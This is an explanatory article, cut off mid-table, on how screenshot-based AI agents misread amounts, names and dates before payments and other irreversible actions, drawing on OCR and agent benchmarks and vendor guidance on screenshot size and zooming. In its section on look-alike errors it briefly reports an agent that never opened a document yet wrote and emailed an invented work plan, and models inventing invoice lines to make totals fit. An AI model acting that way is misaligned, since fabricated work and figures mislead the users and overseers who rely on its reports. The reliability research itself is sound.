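# Misreading on-screen text, amounts and recipients before consequential agent actions

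## What a misreading is, and when it becomes an action

A screenshot agent is an AI system that sees a computer only through pictures of its screen and controls it with the mouse and keyboard. The agent is built around a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including the agent's next action. Because the agent uses the same screen and controls as a person would, it can fill in a web form, use a bank's payment page or navigate an old stock-control program without a special connection to the software.

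A drawback of screenshot agents is that they read facts from images. When two programs exchange an invoice directly, they send the amount as characters. A screenshot agent receives pixels, and its model has to work out that they show £1,480.00. The model usually gets this right, but when it does not, the agent may pay, order or send something based on the wrong figure.

A value here is on-screen text that an action depends on, such as an amount, quantity, date, account number or recipient. A misreading happens when the model takes a value to be something other than what the screen shows, or misses it.

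### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's early web agent, Operator, describes a repeating cycle of perception, reasoning and action. Google's current developer guide breaks the same cycle into four steps. An application sends the model the user's instruction and a screenshot. The model returns an action, such as a click at certain coordinates. The application carries out the action, then takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model. The cycle repeats until the task ends.

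This cycle does not require the model to look at anything twice. The model works from a screenshot, and a few turns later it may be working from its own notes about that screenshot.

An agent may also take several actions after seeing the screen only once. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on Claude, describes batches in which Claude returns a click, some typing and a closing screenshot together. A batch can complete a multistep action within one turn, so the guide tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put that check before each action in the batch. Without the check, an agent could in principle choose a payee, type an amount and press Pay before it sees the screen again.

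### One payment, five stages

In an invented example, a small firm asks its agent to pay an invoice from Marlow Joinery Ltd for 8 doors at £185.00 each, £1,480.00 in all. The due date is written as 06/02/2027, which in Britain means 6 February. The agent has to find the invoice in a list of unpaid bills, copy its details into the bank's payment form and confirm the payment. The list also includes a bill for £1,430.00 from a different company, Marlow Joiners Ltd.

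On its way from the invoice to the bank, each value passes through five stages, and each stage has its own error.

| Stage | What should happen | The error at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed | The screen shows the value whole, legible and up to date | Display fault: a narrow column hides the last digits, or the page shows an old figure |
| Read | The model turns the picture into the right text and takes the right meaning from it | Misreading |
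| Matched | The agent ties the value to the right row, person, product or account | Wrong-entry error |
| Entered | The agent types or selects the value in the form | Entry error: wrong characters, or the right ones in the wrong field |
| Committed | The agent confirms the finished form | Premature commit: the agent confirms before anything has compared the form with the invoice |

In the simplest failure, the model reads £1,480 as £1,430, and Marlow Joinery gets £50 less than the firm owes it.

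The agent can also make a wrong-entry error, in which the model reads every character correctly but the text belongs to a different row, person, product or account than the one the user meant. If the agent picks Marlow Joiners Ltd, it pays a company that nobody asked it to pay, and the bill for the doors stays unpaid.

An agent can misread the date even if it transcribes every character correctly. If it reads 06/02/2027 on a British invoice in the American order, it schedules the payment for 2 June instead of 6 February, 116 days late. A character-by-character comparison with the screen would not catch the error.

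Finally, the agent may read the supplier's account number correctly but swap two digits while typing it. If the bank does not reject the number, the money may go to a stranger.

These errors can also reinforce each other. Once the model has misread the amount as £1,430, a search of the list for a Marlow bill of that amount finds exactly one match, which is for the wrong company. That match then seems to confirm the misread amount.

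*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures by six computer-use agents on long office tasks, includes a case in which none of the later stages stopped a wrong value. A document listed ten award categories, and the agent, EvoCUA-32B, had to order a trophy for each. It counted nine, set the quantity to nine and placed the order. Strictly, the agent miscounted legible lines rather than misreading a digit, but the effect on the order form was the same.

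### Errors that resemble a misreading

Several failures besides misreading can cause the same wrong payment. The saved screenshots and the model's written reasoning usually show which failure occurred.

In a misclick, the agent has the right value and the right target, but the click or the typing lands elsewhere. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that opened the correct box for a new post but typed its draft into the browser's search bar, because the box did not have the keyboard focus. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how such agents fail, counts a failure as a grounding error, its term for a misclick, only if the model named the correct target in its reasoning. In the Marlow case, clicking one row too low and choosing the wrong supplier both pay Marlow Joiners, so the two errors can be told apart only by reading the agent's reasoning.

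An invented value appears in no screenshot. In another case from Hu and colleagues, the user asked GPT 5.5 to summarise a project document and email it for sign-off. The agent never opened the document. It wrote and sent a work plan with named collaborators and a deadline of 26 June.

When a screen is stale, the model correctly reads a picture that is out of date. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, built a test around an authenticator code that expires while the agent is still working, so an agent can type the code exactly as it saw it and still fail. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, define a stale action as one that was valid when the model generated it but became invalid because the screen changed. They cite an average gap of 6.51 seconds between observation and execution on OSWorld, a standard collection of desktop tasks, and an invoice total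 can easily change in that time.

A misunderstood instruction leaves every value intact. The user asks the agent to prepare the Marlow payment for approval, and the agent pays it.

Other researchers make much the same distinctions. *OSReward* (2026), a project on grading agents' work, classifies misread on-screen text as a perception error, separate from action errors such as wrong keystrokes. It also has a class for memory errors, in which an agent takes in a fact and later contradicts it. If an agent reads £1,480 correctly but types £1,430 twenty steps later, that could be a memory error.

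Hu and colleagues had annotators trace each of 619 failed runs to a root cause, meaning the earliest mistake that the agent did not undo and without which it could still have finished the task.

| Root cause in Hu and colleagues | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Reports facts for which the run holds no evidence | 9.1% |
| Works on the wrong records, objects or time range | 8.1% |
| Has the right target, but the action lands elsewhere | 6.0% |
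| Misses or misreads a visible value, field, text or requirement | 5.8% |
| Enters the wrong text, value or parameter | 5.8% |
| Pursues the wrong goal | 3.9% |

Misread or missed details account for 5.8% of the failures, or about 36 runs. This figure can't show how often agents misread values, because it doesn't count the values they read correctly. It may also understate the problem for agents that work only from images, because four of the six agents could use a command line, which let them receive text directly. None of the six is from the newest generation of models.

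### Why the error goes unnoticed

A misclick tends to be obvious at once, because the wrong menu opens or the box stays empty. Hu and colleagues say more generally that execution errors become visible in the next screenshot, while errors of planning and perception can remain hidden in the agent's history for a long time.

If an agent misreads £1,480.00 as £1,430.00, the bank's form accepts the wrong amount without an error message, because the sum is well-formed, the payee exists and the account has the funds. To a person glancing over the form, the wrong amount looks as plausible as the right one. It can look more plausible if the mistake came from rewriting, in which a model replaces legible but unlikely text with something likelier.

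Checking the screen after each action is of limited help here. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes its actions succeeded without checking, and suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after each step and judge whether the outcome is right. This catches a button that did not respond, but it misses the error in the Marlow payment because the confirmation page and the model's notes both show £1,430.00. Only comparing that amount with the invoice itself would expose the error, and by then the invoice may be many screens back.

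Hu and colleagues found that half of the errors took 17 steps or more to become explicit. In 361 of the 602 runs where the error surfaced, the first evidence came at the last step. The agents kept only their 20 most recent screenshots, so by the time something looked wrong, the screenshot that could have explained it had often been dropped or was about to be.

The same researchers then gave each agent its own failed runs, at points from 0 to 25 steps after the mistake, without telling it that anything was wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, recognising a problem in the earlier work in 44.0% of cases at one of those points. The other five agents never reached 33%. Agents that recognised a problem were only slightly more likely to complete the task, doing so in 15.6% of runs on average, against 12.2% when they did not recognise one. These figures cover all kinds of error, and there is little reason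 to expect agents to do better with misreadings, since a wrong but plausible number leaves fewer traces than most mistakes.

### Irreversible steps

Before the agent presses Pay, someone can easily correct a misread amount by retyping it. The misreading leads to a loss when the agent takes an irreversible step, meaning an action that nobody can undo, or that someone can undo only with effort or expense. Paying, sending and deleting are the usual examples.

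Researchers disagree about which effects count as irreversible. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent cannot restore the earlier state by itself, so every sent email counts. *Task-State Governance* (2026) has a middle category for effects that a second action can offset, such as a mistaken notification that can be followed by a cancellation message. It reserves "irreversible" for things like financial settlements and account deletion.

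Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, offer the most detailed scheme, with five classes that run from no effect to irreversible. They set three conditions for an exact restoration: somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, the person or program responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment fails the second and third conditions as soon as it leaves the account. They class deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message.

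They seem right on this last point, at least about recipients. When Operator emailed the wrong person during OpenAI's testing, no follow-up message could have undone the delivery.

Applied to everyday steps, these ideas give a rough order, from cheapest to costliest to undo. The placing of each step is a judgement.

| Step | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|
| Typing in a form before submitting it | Clearing the field |
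| Scheduling a payment for a later date | Cancelling before that date |
| Paying the right supplier too little | A second payment, and perhaps a late fee |
| Ordering the wrong goods or quantity | A cancellation or a return, with its costs |
| Paying the right supplier too much | A refund, which the supplier must agree to |
| Paying the wrong company or account | The help of the bank and of a recipient who owes the payer no favours |
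| Deleting a record that has no backup | Rebuilding it by hand, if anyone can |
| Sending private details to the wrong person | Nothing undoes it |

Such placings are easy to dispute. When Sufi, with AI assistance, reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings, only 75 of the classes matched, and most of the rest moved towards "harder to undo". How hard a mistake is to undo also depends on the circumstances. Reading £1,480 as £1,430 is easy to fix because the firm can send another £50, but after the reverse mistake it has to ask for money back.

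*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) gives a way to measure how hard an action is to undo. In its shopping agent example, returning an item has a cost of 10 and every other action has a cost of 1. It also distinguishes the lowest cost of undoing an action if things go well from the worst-case cost of a route guaranteed to undo it. For money sent to Marlow Joiners, the lowest-cost route is one polite email and a prompt refund. No route is guaranteed, because nothing the agent can do on a screen ensures that the company will refund the money. A cautious ranking therefore uses the worst case.

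Google recommends against using its tool for actions where serious errors cannot be corrected, and Anthropic recommends against using Claude without human oversight for tasks that demand perfect precision. A supplier payment arguably falls under both warnings. *Revisable by Design* (2026) supports this caution with a small formal result: once an agent has taken a step that can be compensated for but not undone, no algorithm can avoid having to compensate for it. The remaining options are to change the tools so that more steps can be fully undone, or to arrange the work so that the irreversible step comes as late as possible.

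## How a model turns a picture of text into the wrong text

A vision-language model can turn £1,480.00 into £1,430.00 for two reasons. The third digit may be unclear in the picture, so the model has to choose between an 8 and a 3, which have similar shapes, and sometimes chooses wrongly. Or the digit may be clear, but the model writes a 3 because the surrounding text makes that reading more likely.

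### From pixels to words

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of a vision-language model as a vision encoder, a language model and a connector between them. With this design, reading a screenshot takes four steps.

1. The vision encoder cuts the picture into a grid of small squares called patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side. The grid takes no account of where characters begin and end, so one patch may hold the right half of a 4 and the left half of an 8.
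2. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers that describes what the patch and its surroundings look like.
3. The connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model handles words.
4. The language model writes its output one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or one or more digits.

In the last step, the model gives every possible next token a probability, p(next token | image, text so far). The text so far includes the user's instruction, the agent's notes and what the model has just written. The language prior is the probability the model would give a piece of text without the image. The model's output depends on both the image and this prior.

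Suppose the contact at Marlow Joinery spells his name Micheal, an uncommon but real spelling. Say the image favours "Micheal" over "Michael" by 20 to 1, while the language prior favours "Michael" by 100 to 1. Multiplying the odds gives 5 to 1 for "Michael", so the model writes the wrong name although the letters were legible. (The numbers are invented, and a real model does not keep the two sources of evidence in separate boxes, but the arithmetic shows how a prior can beat a clear picture.)

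The prior has less effect on digits. After "£1,4", it gives an 8 and a 3 similar probabilities, so the odds stay close to those from the image alone. If those odds are 20 to 1 in favour of the 8, the model should be wrong in about one of every 21 such readings. If the text is faint and the odds drop to 2 to 1, it should be wrong in about one of every three.

### What traditional OCR does instead

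A traditional OCR program such as Tesseract finds the lines of text in a picture and scores which characters the shapes along each line most resemble, rather than composing text token by token. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading or Guessing?* that the traditional method ties the length and alphabet of the output more closely to the image.

Vision-language models therefore make different errors from traditional text-recognition programs. A traditional program might misread "Micheal" as "Mlcheal", but it is unlikely to change it to "Michael". It might also misread an amount as "£1,4B0.00", which a bank's form would reject. A vision-language model's mistakes tend to be well-formed, so the form would accept a wrong amount.

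### FaithC4: altered words on clear pages

Lee and colleagues at Amazon built a test called FaithC4 to measure how often models rewrite legible text. They took 1,455 single pages of web text (500 English, 500 Chinese and 455 Korean), changed about 5% of the characters and rendered the result as sharp page images. A model that reads faithfully should reproduce the altered words exactly as printed.

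Words were altered in three ways. Scrambling shuffles the inner letters, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Look-alike substitution replaces letters with similarly shaped ones, producing "stsndord". Random substitution produces "xkpmewqi". Chinese pages had no scrambled version because Chinese does not put spaces between words.

Fifteen systems then transcribed the pages: eight general-purpose vision-language models, five vision-language models trained specially for OCR, and two traditional programs, Tesseract and docTR. The general-purpose models received only an instruction to transcribe all the text on the page, with no mention of mistakes. The main measure was word error rate, the number of words that a system replaced, dropped or added, divided by the number of words on the page.

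On the English pages, the alterations raised the word error rate of the traditional programs by at most 0.72 percentage points. The OCR-trained models' error rates rose by 0.10 to 3.42 points, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. General-purpose models had the largest increases, up to 6.90 points, though Gemini-3-Flash's increase never exceeded 0.23 points.

Here are the results of Lee and colleagues for some of the systems on scrambled English pages:

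| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Scrambled words misread | Share of those errors that were rewriting | Errors on unaltered words, clean page → scrambled page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0.40% → 0.57% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0.57% → 0.68% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | OCR-trained | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16% | 0.37% → 0.93% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | OCR-trained | 3.42 | 4.81% | 59% | 0.42% → 3.76% |
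| Gemini-3-Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0.35% → 0.41% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 3.37% | 24% | 0.73% → 2.45% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27% | 0.35% → 2.18% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46% | 1.34% → 7.89% |

The rewriting percentages are shares of errors, though the paper's prose sometimes presents them as shares of all scrambled words. The model olmOCR-2-7B misread fewer than 5% of scrambled words. Multiplying the two columns suggests that it rewrote about 2.8% of all scrambled words and that Qwen3.5-4B rewrote about 0.8%, so rewriting was uncommon even on pages designed to provoke it.

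Direct rewriting also explains little of the rise in word error rate. About 7% of the words on an English page were scrambled, so direct rewriting added only roughly 0.2 points of the 3.42-point rise in olmOCR-2-7B's error rate. Most of the added errors were in unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B made 7.3 times as many errors on those words as on a clean page, olmOCR-2-7B made about nine times as many, and Gemini-3-Flash made only 1.2 times as many.

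Lee and colleagues suspect that rewriting and this spread share a cause, because systems that rewrite more also tend to make more errors elsewhere. The two don't always rise together, though. In LightOnOCR-2-1B, another OCR-trained model, rewriting made up 54% of errors, twice the share in Qwen3.5-4B, yet errors spread less on its pages. A misspelt product line on an invoice could plausibly make an agent more likely to misread a correctly spelt line nearby. Any effect on the amounts is unknown, because FaithC4 altered only words made entirely of letters.

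The pattern varies by language. Altering the pages reduced most models' accuracy more in Korean than in English, and even Gemini-3-Flash's error rate rose by 1.6 points on average. The Chinese results are mixed, and Qwen3-VL-4B did no worse on altered pages than on clean ones. Tesseract's steadiness is less useful outside English, because its word error rate was already 40% on clean Korean pages.

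Two remedies helped only partly. Larger models in the Qwen family read clean pages better, but their faithfulness to altered pages did not improve steadily beyond about 4 billion parameters. Telling two Qwen models to copy everything exactly and correct nothing cut the rise in errors on altered pages by roughly 30% to 50%. But it also raised Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%, which makes it a poor choice for an agent that mostly sees clean text.

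### Inside one model

Lee and colleagues also examined what happens inside Qwen3-VL-4B as it reads. They highlighted one word on each of 500 English pages, asked the model to name it, and repeated this with the altered versions of the word. They measured how similar the model's internal vectors were for the original word and the altered one at every fourth one of the language model's 36 layers and at the last. A similarity of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction.

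In the early layers, the vectors were almost identical, with a similarity above 0.999. By the last layer, the similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for look-alikes and 0.32 for random strings. The model rewrote 4.9% of the scrambled words and 6.0% of the look-alikes, but none of the random strings. This makes sense because "xkpmewqi" resembles no real word that the prior could lead the model to substitute.

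Qwen3-VL-4B gave a scrambled word up to twice as much attention as the original (attention is the weight that the model puts on each part of its input), which suggests that it does not rewrite words because it overlooks the odd spelling. The model was more likely to rewrite a word when scrambling had moved its internal vector less. Of the 20 scrambled words that the model rewrote, 19 were in the quarter of the sample whose vectors had moved least.

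The model rewrote shorter scrambled words more often: 8% to 10% of those with four to six letters, 3% of those with seven, and none of the 138 with eight or more. Lee and colleagues reason that a longer word has more letters to shuffle, so scrambling moves its vector further from the original. The general trend looks solid, but the sharp cutoff at eight letters rests on 20 rewritten words in one small model, and other models may well behave differently. These words were also thoroughly scrambled, whereas a long name with a single unusual letter stays close to its common form, so its length may offer little protection.

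In about 4% of cases in the same experiment, the model gave a word that matched neither version, usually a prominent word from elsewhere on the page. For example, it answered "keto" when the highlighted word was "health", on a page that listed an audiobook about the keto diet. On a list of unpaid bills, a similar mistake could produce another supplier's name.

### Fluent text that the page does not support

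Two studies of older documents found related behaviour in other languages and on real scans.

Karamolegkou and colleagues tested five vision-language models against two traditional programs, Tesseract and Kraken, on printed editions of Ancient Greek and Arabic texts. For a controlled comparison, they rendered passages with either the words shuffled or the characters changed. Shuffling the words made little difference. Changing characters raised the vision-language models' character error rate by 13 to 42 points in Greek and 11 to 26 in Arabic, while the traditional programs' rate rose by 3 to 6 points in both.

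This fits the idea that models repair unlikely text, but the researchers note that unfamiliar strings may also be harder for models to read. To separate the explanations, they removed the image of the Greek page and measured how much probability three of the models assigned to their own wrong words. For olmOCR-2-7B, wrongly substituted words depended less on the image than its ordinary confusions of similar letters did, which suggests that the substitutions came from the model's expectations about likely text. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3-VL-2B showed no clear difference. A fluent wrong word is weak evidence that a model ignored the image, because some of these errors start from the image itself.

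The remedies were just as inconsistent. One method, M3ID, pushes a model towards tokens that the image makes more likely. For both Qwen models, it reduced errors in Greek but increased them in Arabic.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) ran 17 systems on 175 unaltered, mostly typewritten documents from the archives of the Uruguayan dictatorship, which survive as noisy microfilm scans. The vision-language models did much better than the traditional programs on the usual measure, character error rate. The best vision-language model, Qwen 3.6, had a median rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for the best traditional program.

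The transcripts themselves were less impressive. Several models corrected the original typists' spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6, for example, changed the misspelt "avejas" but left "permamentes" alone. Some replaced a person's name or a country with a different one, usually where the scan was clearly legible. Some added people to lists of names. Where a region held no readable text, most of the models shown in the paper made up plausible words, although their prompt told them to mark unreadable text and invent nothing.

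The paper gives examples of these errors but doesn't count them, so it can't show how common they are. It shows that a low character error rate can hide them, because swapping one surname for another changes only a few characters out of thousands. In a payment, those few characters may be the only ones that matter.

### Names and email addresses

A model that corrects spelling as it reads can get names wrong, because unusual spellings of names are normal and correct. Changing "prbolem" to "problem" arguably helps the user. But if the model changes micheal@marlowjoinery.example to michael@marlowjoinery.example, the message bounces or reaches a different employee, and nothing else in the address would reveal the mistake.

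"Micheal" swaps two inner letters of "Michael", as FaithC4's scrambling does. But that experiment didn't test email addresses, and a model may treat them more literally than prose. The claim that models misread addresses in the same way is inferred from the results on ordinary words and from the altered names in the Uruguayan documents.

Models can also misread letters because their shapes are similar. Lee and colleagues used confusions such as "m" and "rn", "d" and "cl", "h" and "n", and "l" and capital "I". A surname such as Harnes can become Hames this way, even without the influence of the language prior. When a rare name contains such a pair, the shape is ambiguous and the prior favors the more common name. Look-alike letters also weaken traditional OCR. On English pages, they caused Tesseract's largest rise in errors, about four times the rise from scrambling.

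Models also misread random strings such as product codes and wallet addresses, even though the prior has no likelier text to replace them with. The reasons belong in the discussion of how models copy values into forms.

### Digits

The best direct evidence on digits comes from scanned documents. *TreasuryQA Bench* (Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current agents on 70 questions about an archive of scanned US Treasury records, giving each agent three attempts per question. A misread digit was the most common cause of failure, accounting for 36% of the 1,269 failed attempts. More than a quarter of the wrong numbers differed from the right one in a single digit.

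Misread digits affected 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. The agent most often confused an 8 with a 6 or a 9. In one task, the correct figure was $6,679,298,407.45, with a faint 8 before the last comma. Sixteen of the 30 attempts gave a 6 in its place, and 11 were right.

These rates probably overstate the risk of misreading a screen. The researchers chose figures they could check against a table's own totals, which favoured faint and difficult ones, and the agents mostly relied on text from a commercial OCR service instead of looking at the page themselves. A payment page is rarely blurry, but it can become so when software shrinks the screenshot before passing it to the model, as the next section explains.

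He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *FinCriticalED*, measured how well 13 systems preserved 9,481 marked facts on 859 pages of financial documents. The spread between systems is striking:

| System in He and colleagues | Numbers | Dates and periods | Currencies and units | Names of companies and roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.1% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.7% | 94.2% |
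| GPT-5 | 66.8% | 94.5% | 92.4% | 89.2% |
| PP-OCRv5 (traditional) | 95.7% | 90.3% | 90.0% | 86.6% |

The paper calls numbers and units the most fragile facts, which is true of the weaker models, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst on names. GPT-5's low score for numbers doesn't necessarily mean that it misread a third of them. Numbers missing from the transcript also counted as errors, and GPT-5's transcripts overall differed from the page much more than Claude's did. Errors in small marks counted too. Accountants write a loss of 1,200 as (1,200), so a system that dropped the brackets got the fact wrong even if it read every digit correctly.

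Context rarely shows which digit is right, except on an invoice, where the numbers have to add up. In *From Recognition to Reasoning*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,000 receipts and similar documents. Some models, particularly Gemini-3-Pro, occasionally changed an item's price or invented a tax line so that the items added up to the total.

In the Marlow case such a prior would help, since 8 doors at £185.00 come to £1,480.00. It would do harm if the joiner had taken £50 off the total without listing the discount. The true total would then be £1,430.00, but a model that relied on the multiplication might report £1,480.00 or change the unit price to fit the lower total. A later check of the sum would not catch either error.

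The same study found several other errors that matter for payments. A version of Qwen3-VL-4B that the researchers had trained on receipts confused 1 with 7 in invoice numbers. Gemini-3-Pro often made up a plausible invoice number when the document had none. Models also swapped day and month in dates such as 02/03/24, and read "$" as US dollars when the seller's address pointed to Canada or Australia. A sharper picture would fix only the confusion of 1 with 7.

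Traditional OCR doesn't eliminate digit errors. Tesseract and Kraken also misread digits in the Arabic books that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested. A program without a language prior won't change an amount to make it more plausible, but it can still mistake an 8 for a 6.

### Text on real interfaces

All the digit results so far come from documents. Evidence from app and desktop interfaces is thinner.

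*APPSim-Bench* (2026), which tests phone agents in simulated apps, describes an agent that scrolled through a 12-item cart in a simulated Amazon app and correctly reported the cheapest electronics item, a speaker at $199.99. One success can't show how often agents misread prices. The agent also may not have relied on pixels alone, because one of the benchmark's prompts includes a text list of screen elements.

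*OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on long computer and phone tasks, reports that agents working only from screenshots commonly misread text, especially in forms and calendars, but gives no rate. In *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels*, Xu and Wang (2026) used a small model to read half-size phone screenshots. Most of its misreadings were elements it missed entirely, and when it got a piece of text wrong, it tended to make the same mistake each time.

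*Coati* (2026), a project on phone agents, compared a vision-language model with two OCR programs on the same 96 annotated phrases. The vision-language model matched 91%, the traditional program PP-OCR matched all 96, and another OCR model built for phones matched 77%. Traditional OCR can therefore beat a vision-language model on interface text, but it depends on the program. The test used phrases, so the result may not carry over to amounts.

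Some current models hardly rewrite at all. In FaithC4, none of Gemini-3-Flash's errors on scrambled English words came from rewriting, and its overall losses were as small as those of traditional OCR. It had the same error rate on clean words as Qwen3.5-4B, which did rewrite, so a buyer can't tell from a good score on ordinary text whether a model rewrites. Most of the general-purpose models in FaithC4 were small, and it included none of the agents in TreasuryQA Bench, so FaithC4's averages are a poor guide to the strongest agents now in use.

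Newer models may also be more likely to leave out text they can't read. In *Hawkeye* (2026), a study of barely legible text, GPT-6 Astra returned nothing for 7.4% of video frames with text no more than 20 pixels high, and GPT-5 returned nothing for 14.5%. A missed amount is still a misreading, but a payment form with an empty amount box won't go through, while one with an invented amount can.

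## Capturing the screen so that the text is legible

Models accept images only up to a certain size, and many screens, such as a 4K monitor with 3840×2160 pixels, are larger than that. Software usually shrinks a screenshot of such a screen before the model receives it. This leaves fewer pixels for each character and can blur an amount such as £1,480.00 that was sharp on the screen.

### Image limits

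Anthropic's guide *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (May 2026) gives two size limits for each group of models, and an image has to meet both. For the Claude 4.6 family, the long edge can be at most 1,568 pixels and the image at most 1.15 megapixels. For Opus 4.7, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 3.75 megapixels.

For the 4.6 family, the megapixel limit determines how much a 4K screenshot shrinks. The scale factor is √(1.15 ÷ 8.29), or about 0.37, which reduces the screenshot to about 1430×804 and a digit 14 pixels tall to about 5. For Opus 4.7, the edge limit determines the scale factor, which is 2,576 ÷ 3,840, or about 0.67. The screenshot shrinks to 2576×1449 and the same digit to about 9 pixels tall.

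Anthropic now measures image size in visual tokens instead of megapixels. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, one visual token covers a patch of 28×28 pixels. Claude 4.7 and later models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image, and all other Claude models accept up to 1,568. The edge limits haven't changed. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* explains that the token limit usually decides the final size and can shrink an image even when both sides are within the edge limit. An A4 invoice scanned at 130 dots per inch measures 1075×1520 pixels. It would need 2,145 tokens, so models with the 1,568-token limit receive it at 924×1307 pixels.

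OpenAI lets developers choose a level of detail. For GPT-6 Astra, the default is the same as "original", which leaves a 4K screenshot at full size. The "high" setting shrinks it to fit 2,500 patches of 32×32 pixels, and "low" shrinks it to fit a square of 512 pixels. Google's *Media resolution* gives Gemini 4's limits only in tokens: 1,120 per image by default and 2,240 at "ultra_high", the level that Google recommends for computer use. Without a pixel size for each token, developers can't calculate how tall a digit will be, so they have to test their own screens.

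| Model and setting | Size of a 4K screenshot on arrival | Height of a 14-pixel digit | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 family and older | 1456×819 | 5 pixels | 1,560 |
| Claude 4.7 and later | 2576×1449 | 9 pixels | 4,784 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" | 512×288 | 2 pixels | 173 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2104×1184 | 8 pixels | about 2,930 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3840×2160 | 14 pixels | 9,792 |
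| Gemini 4, default | not given in pixels | unknown | 1,120 |
| Gemini 4, "ultra_high" | not given in pixels | unknown | 2,240 |

(Token counts from different companies aren't comparable, because their patch sizes and prices differ.)

An 8 differs from a 3 only on its left side, where the 8 is closed and the 3 is open. When the digit is 5 pixels tall and about 4 wide, that difference is a single column of greyish pixels. At that size, £1,480.00 is about 30 pixels wide, so one or two of Claude's patches may cover the entire amount and parts of the lines above and below it. With so little evidence in the image, the language prior has more influence on what the model writes.

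An agent may also receive smaller screenshots than its model can take. The sample code in Anthropic's current computer-use guide still applies the limits of 1,568 pixels and 1.15 megapixels. A developer who copies it for a newer model will send 1430×804 screenshots of a 4K screen, although the model can take 2576×1449. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* says that the company's coding tool, Claude Code, shrinks every screenshot, for example from 3456×2234 to about 1372×887 on a 16-inch MacBook Pro, and that no setting changes the target size.

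By default, Claude's API shrinks an ordinary oversized image without warning, though developers can set an option to have it rejected instead. The current computer-use tool always rejects oversized screenshots, so the developer's own code has to shrink them. The developer can then save the exact image the model received and check it when an agent misreads an amount, because the text may have been clear on the monitor but not in the smaller image.

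### Zooming in to read

Claude's computer-use tool has a zoom action that captures one region of the screen at full resolution. Anthropic describes it as a way to read small text that is illegible in a shrunken screenshot.

Suppose Claude receives 1430×804 screenshots of a 4K screen, so each screenshot pixel covers about 2.7 screen pixels in each direction. To read the total on the Marlow invoice, Claude zooms in on the 360×120 region from (900, 300) to (1260, 420). The application converts these coordinates to screen pixels and captures an area of about 967×322. This is small enough to send without shrinking, so the 8 is 14 pixels tall instead of 5. Under the 28-pixel rule, the zoomed image uses 420 tokens, compared with about 1,500 for the full screenshot.

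The application has to capture the region from the screen again, because enlarging a crop of the shrunken screenshot only gives the model a larger image of the same blurred digit.

Zooming also stops helping when the region is too wide, because the result has to fit within the usual screenshot dimensions. A row in a list of unpaid bills may run across the whole screen, with the supplier on the left and the amount on the right. If Claude zooms in on the full row, the application shrinks 3,840 pixels to 1,430 again, and the digits are back to 5 pixels. In this setup, a region wider than about 37% of the screen loses detail. But if Claude zooms in on the amount alone, it can't see which supplier the amount belongs to. Two overlapping zooms would solve this, as would narrowing the window so that the name and the amount sit closer together.

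Claude sometimes zooms without being explicitly told to. Anthropic says it zooms when someone asks about small text or a specific element that isn't legible in the screenshot, such as a file name in a sidebar, a tab title or a button label. If Claude doesn't zoom when expected, Anthropic suggests asking about a particular region or element rather than the whole screen.

"Pay the Marlow Joinery invoice" asks about neither. A model that has misread £1,480 as £1,430 may not notice that the text was hard to read, so it has no reason to take a closer look. For payments, it therefore seems safer to put the zoom in the agent's standing instructions: before typing an amount, account number or date, zoom in on it at its source. (Whether such a second look counts as an independent check is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

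The zoom action also has to be enabled, and the developer's application has to be able to produce the zoomed pictures. The action is on by default in the current version of the tool but was off by default in the previous one. Its definition adds about 410 tokens to each request. The delay probably matters more, since the model has to wait for the picture and then respond again. Zooming in on the payee, the amount and the due date in one batch could save some of that time.

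### Larger text, smaller displays and crops

Developers can also make the text larger before the agent takes a screenshot. The table compares the options for Claude Opus 5.5 and a 4K monitor, at Anthropic's price of $4 per million input tokens. Its figures are for an application that draws digits 14 pixels tall at its normal text size on every display.

| Choice | Digit height on arrival | Tokens | Price per picture | Drawback |
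|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full 4K screenshot | 9 pixels | 4,784 | 1.9 cents | Small text |
| Same, with text at 200% in the application | 19 pixels | 4,784 | 1.9 cents | About a quarter as much content fits |
| Display set to 1920×1080 | 14 pixels | 2,691 | 1.1 cents | About a quarter as much content fits |
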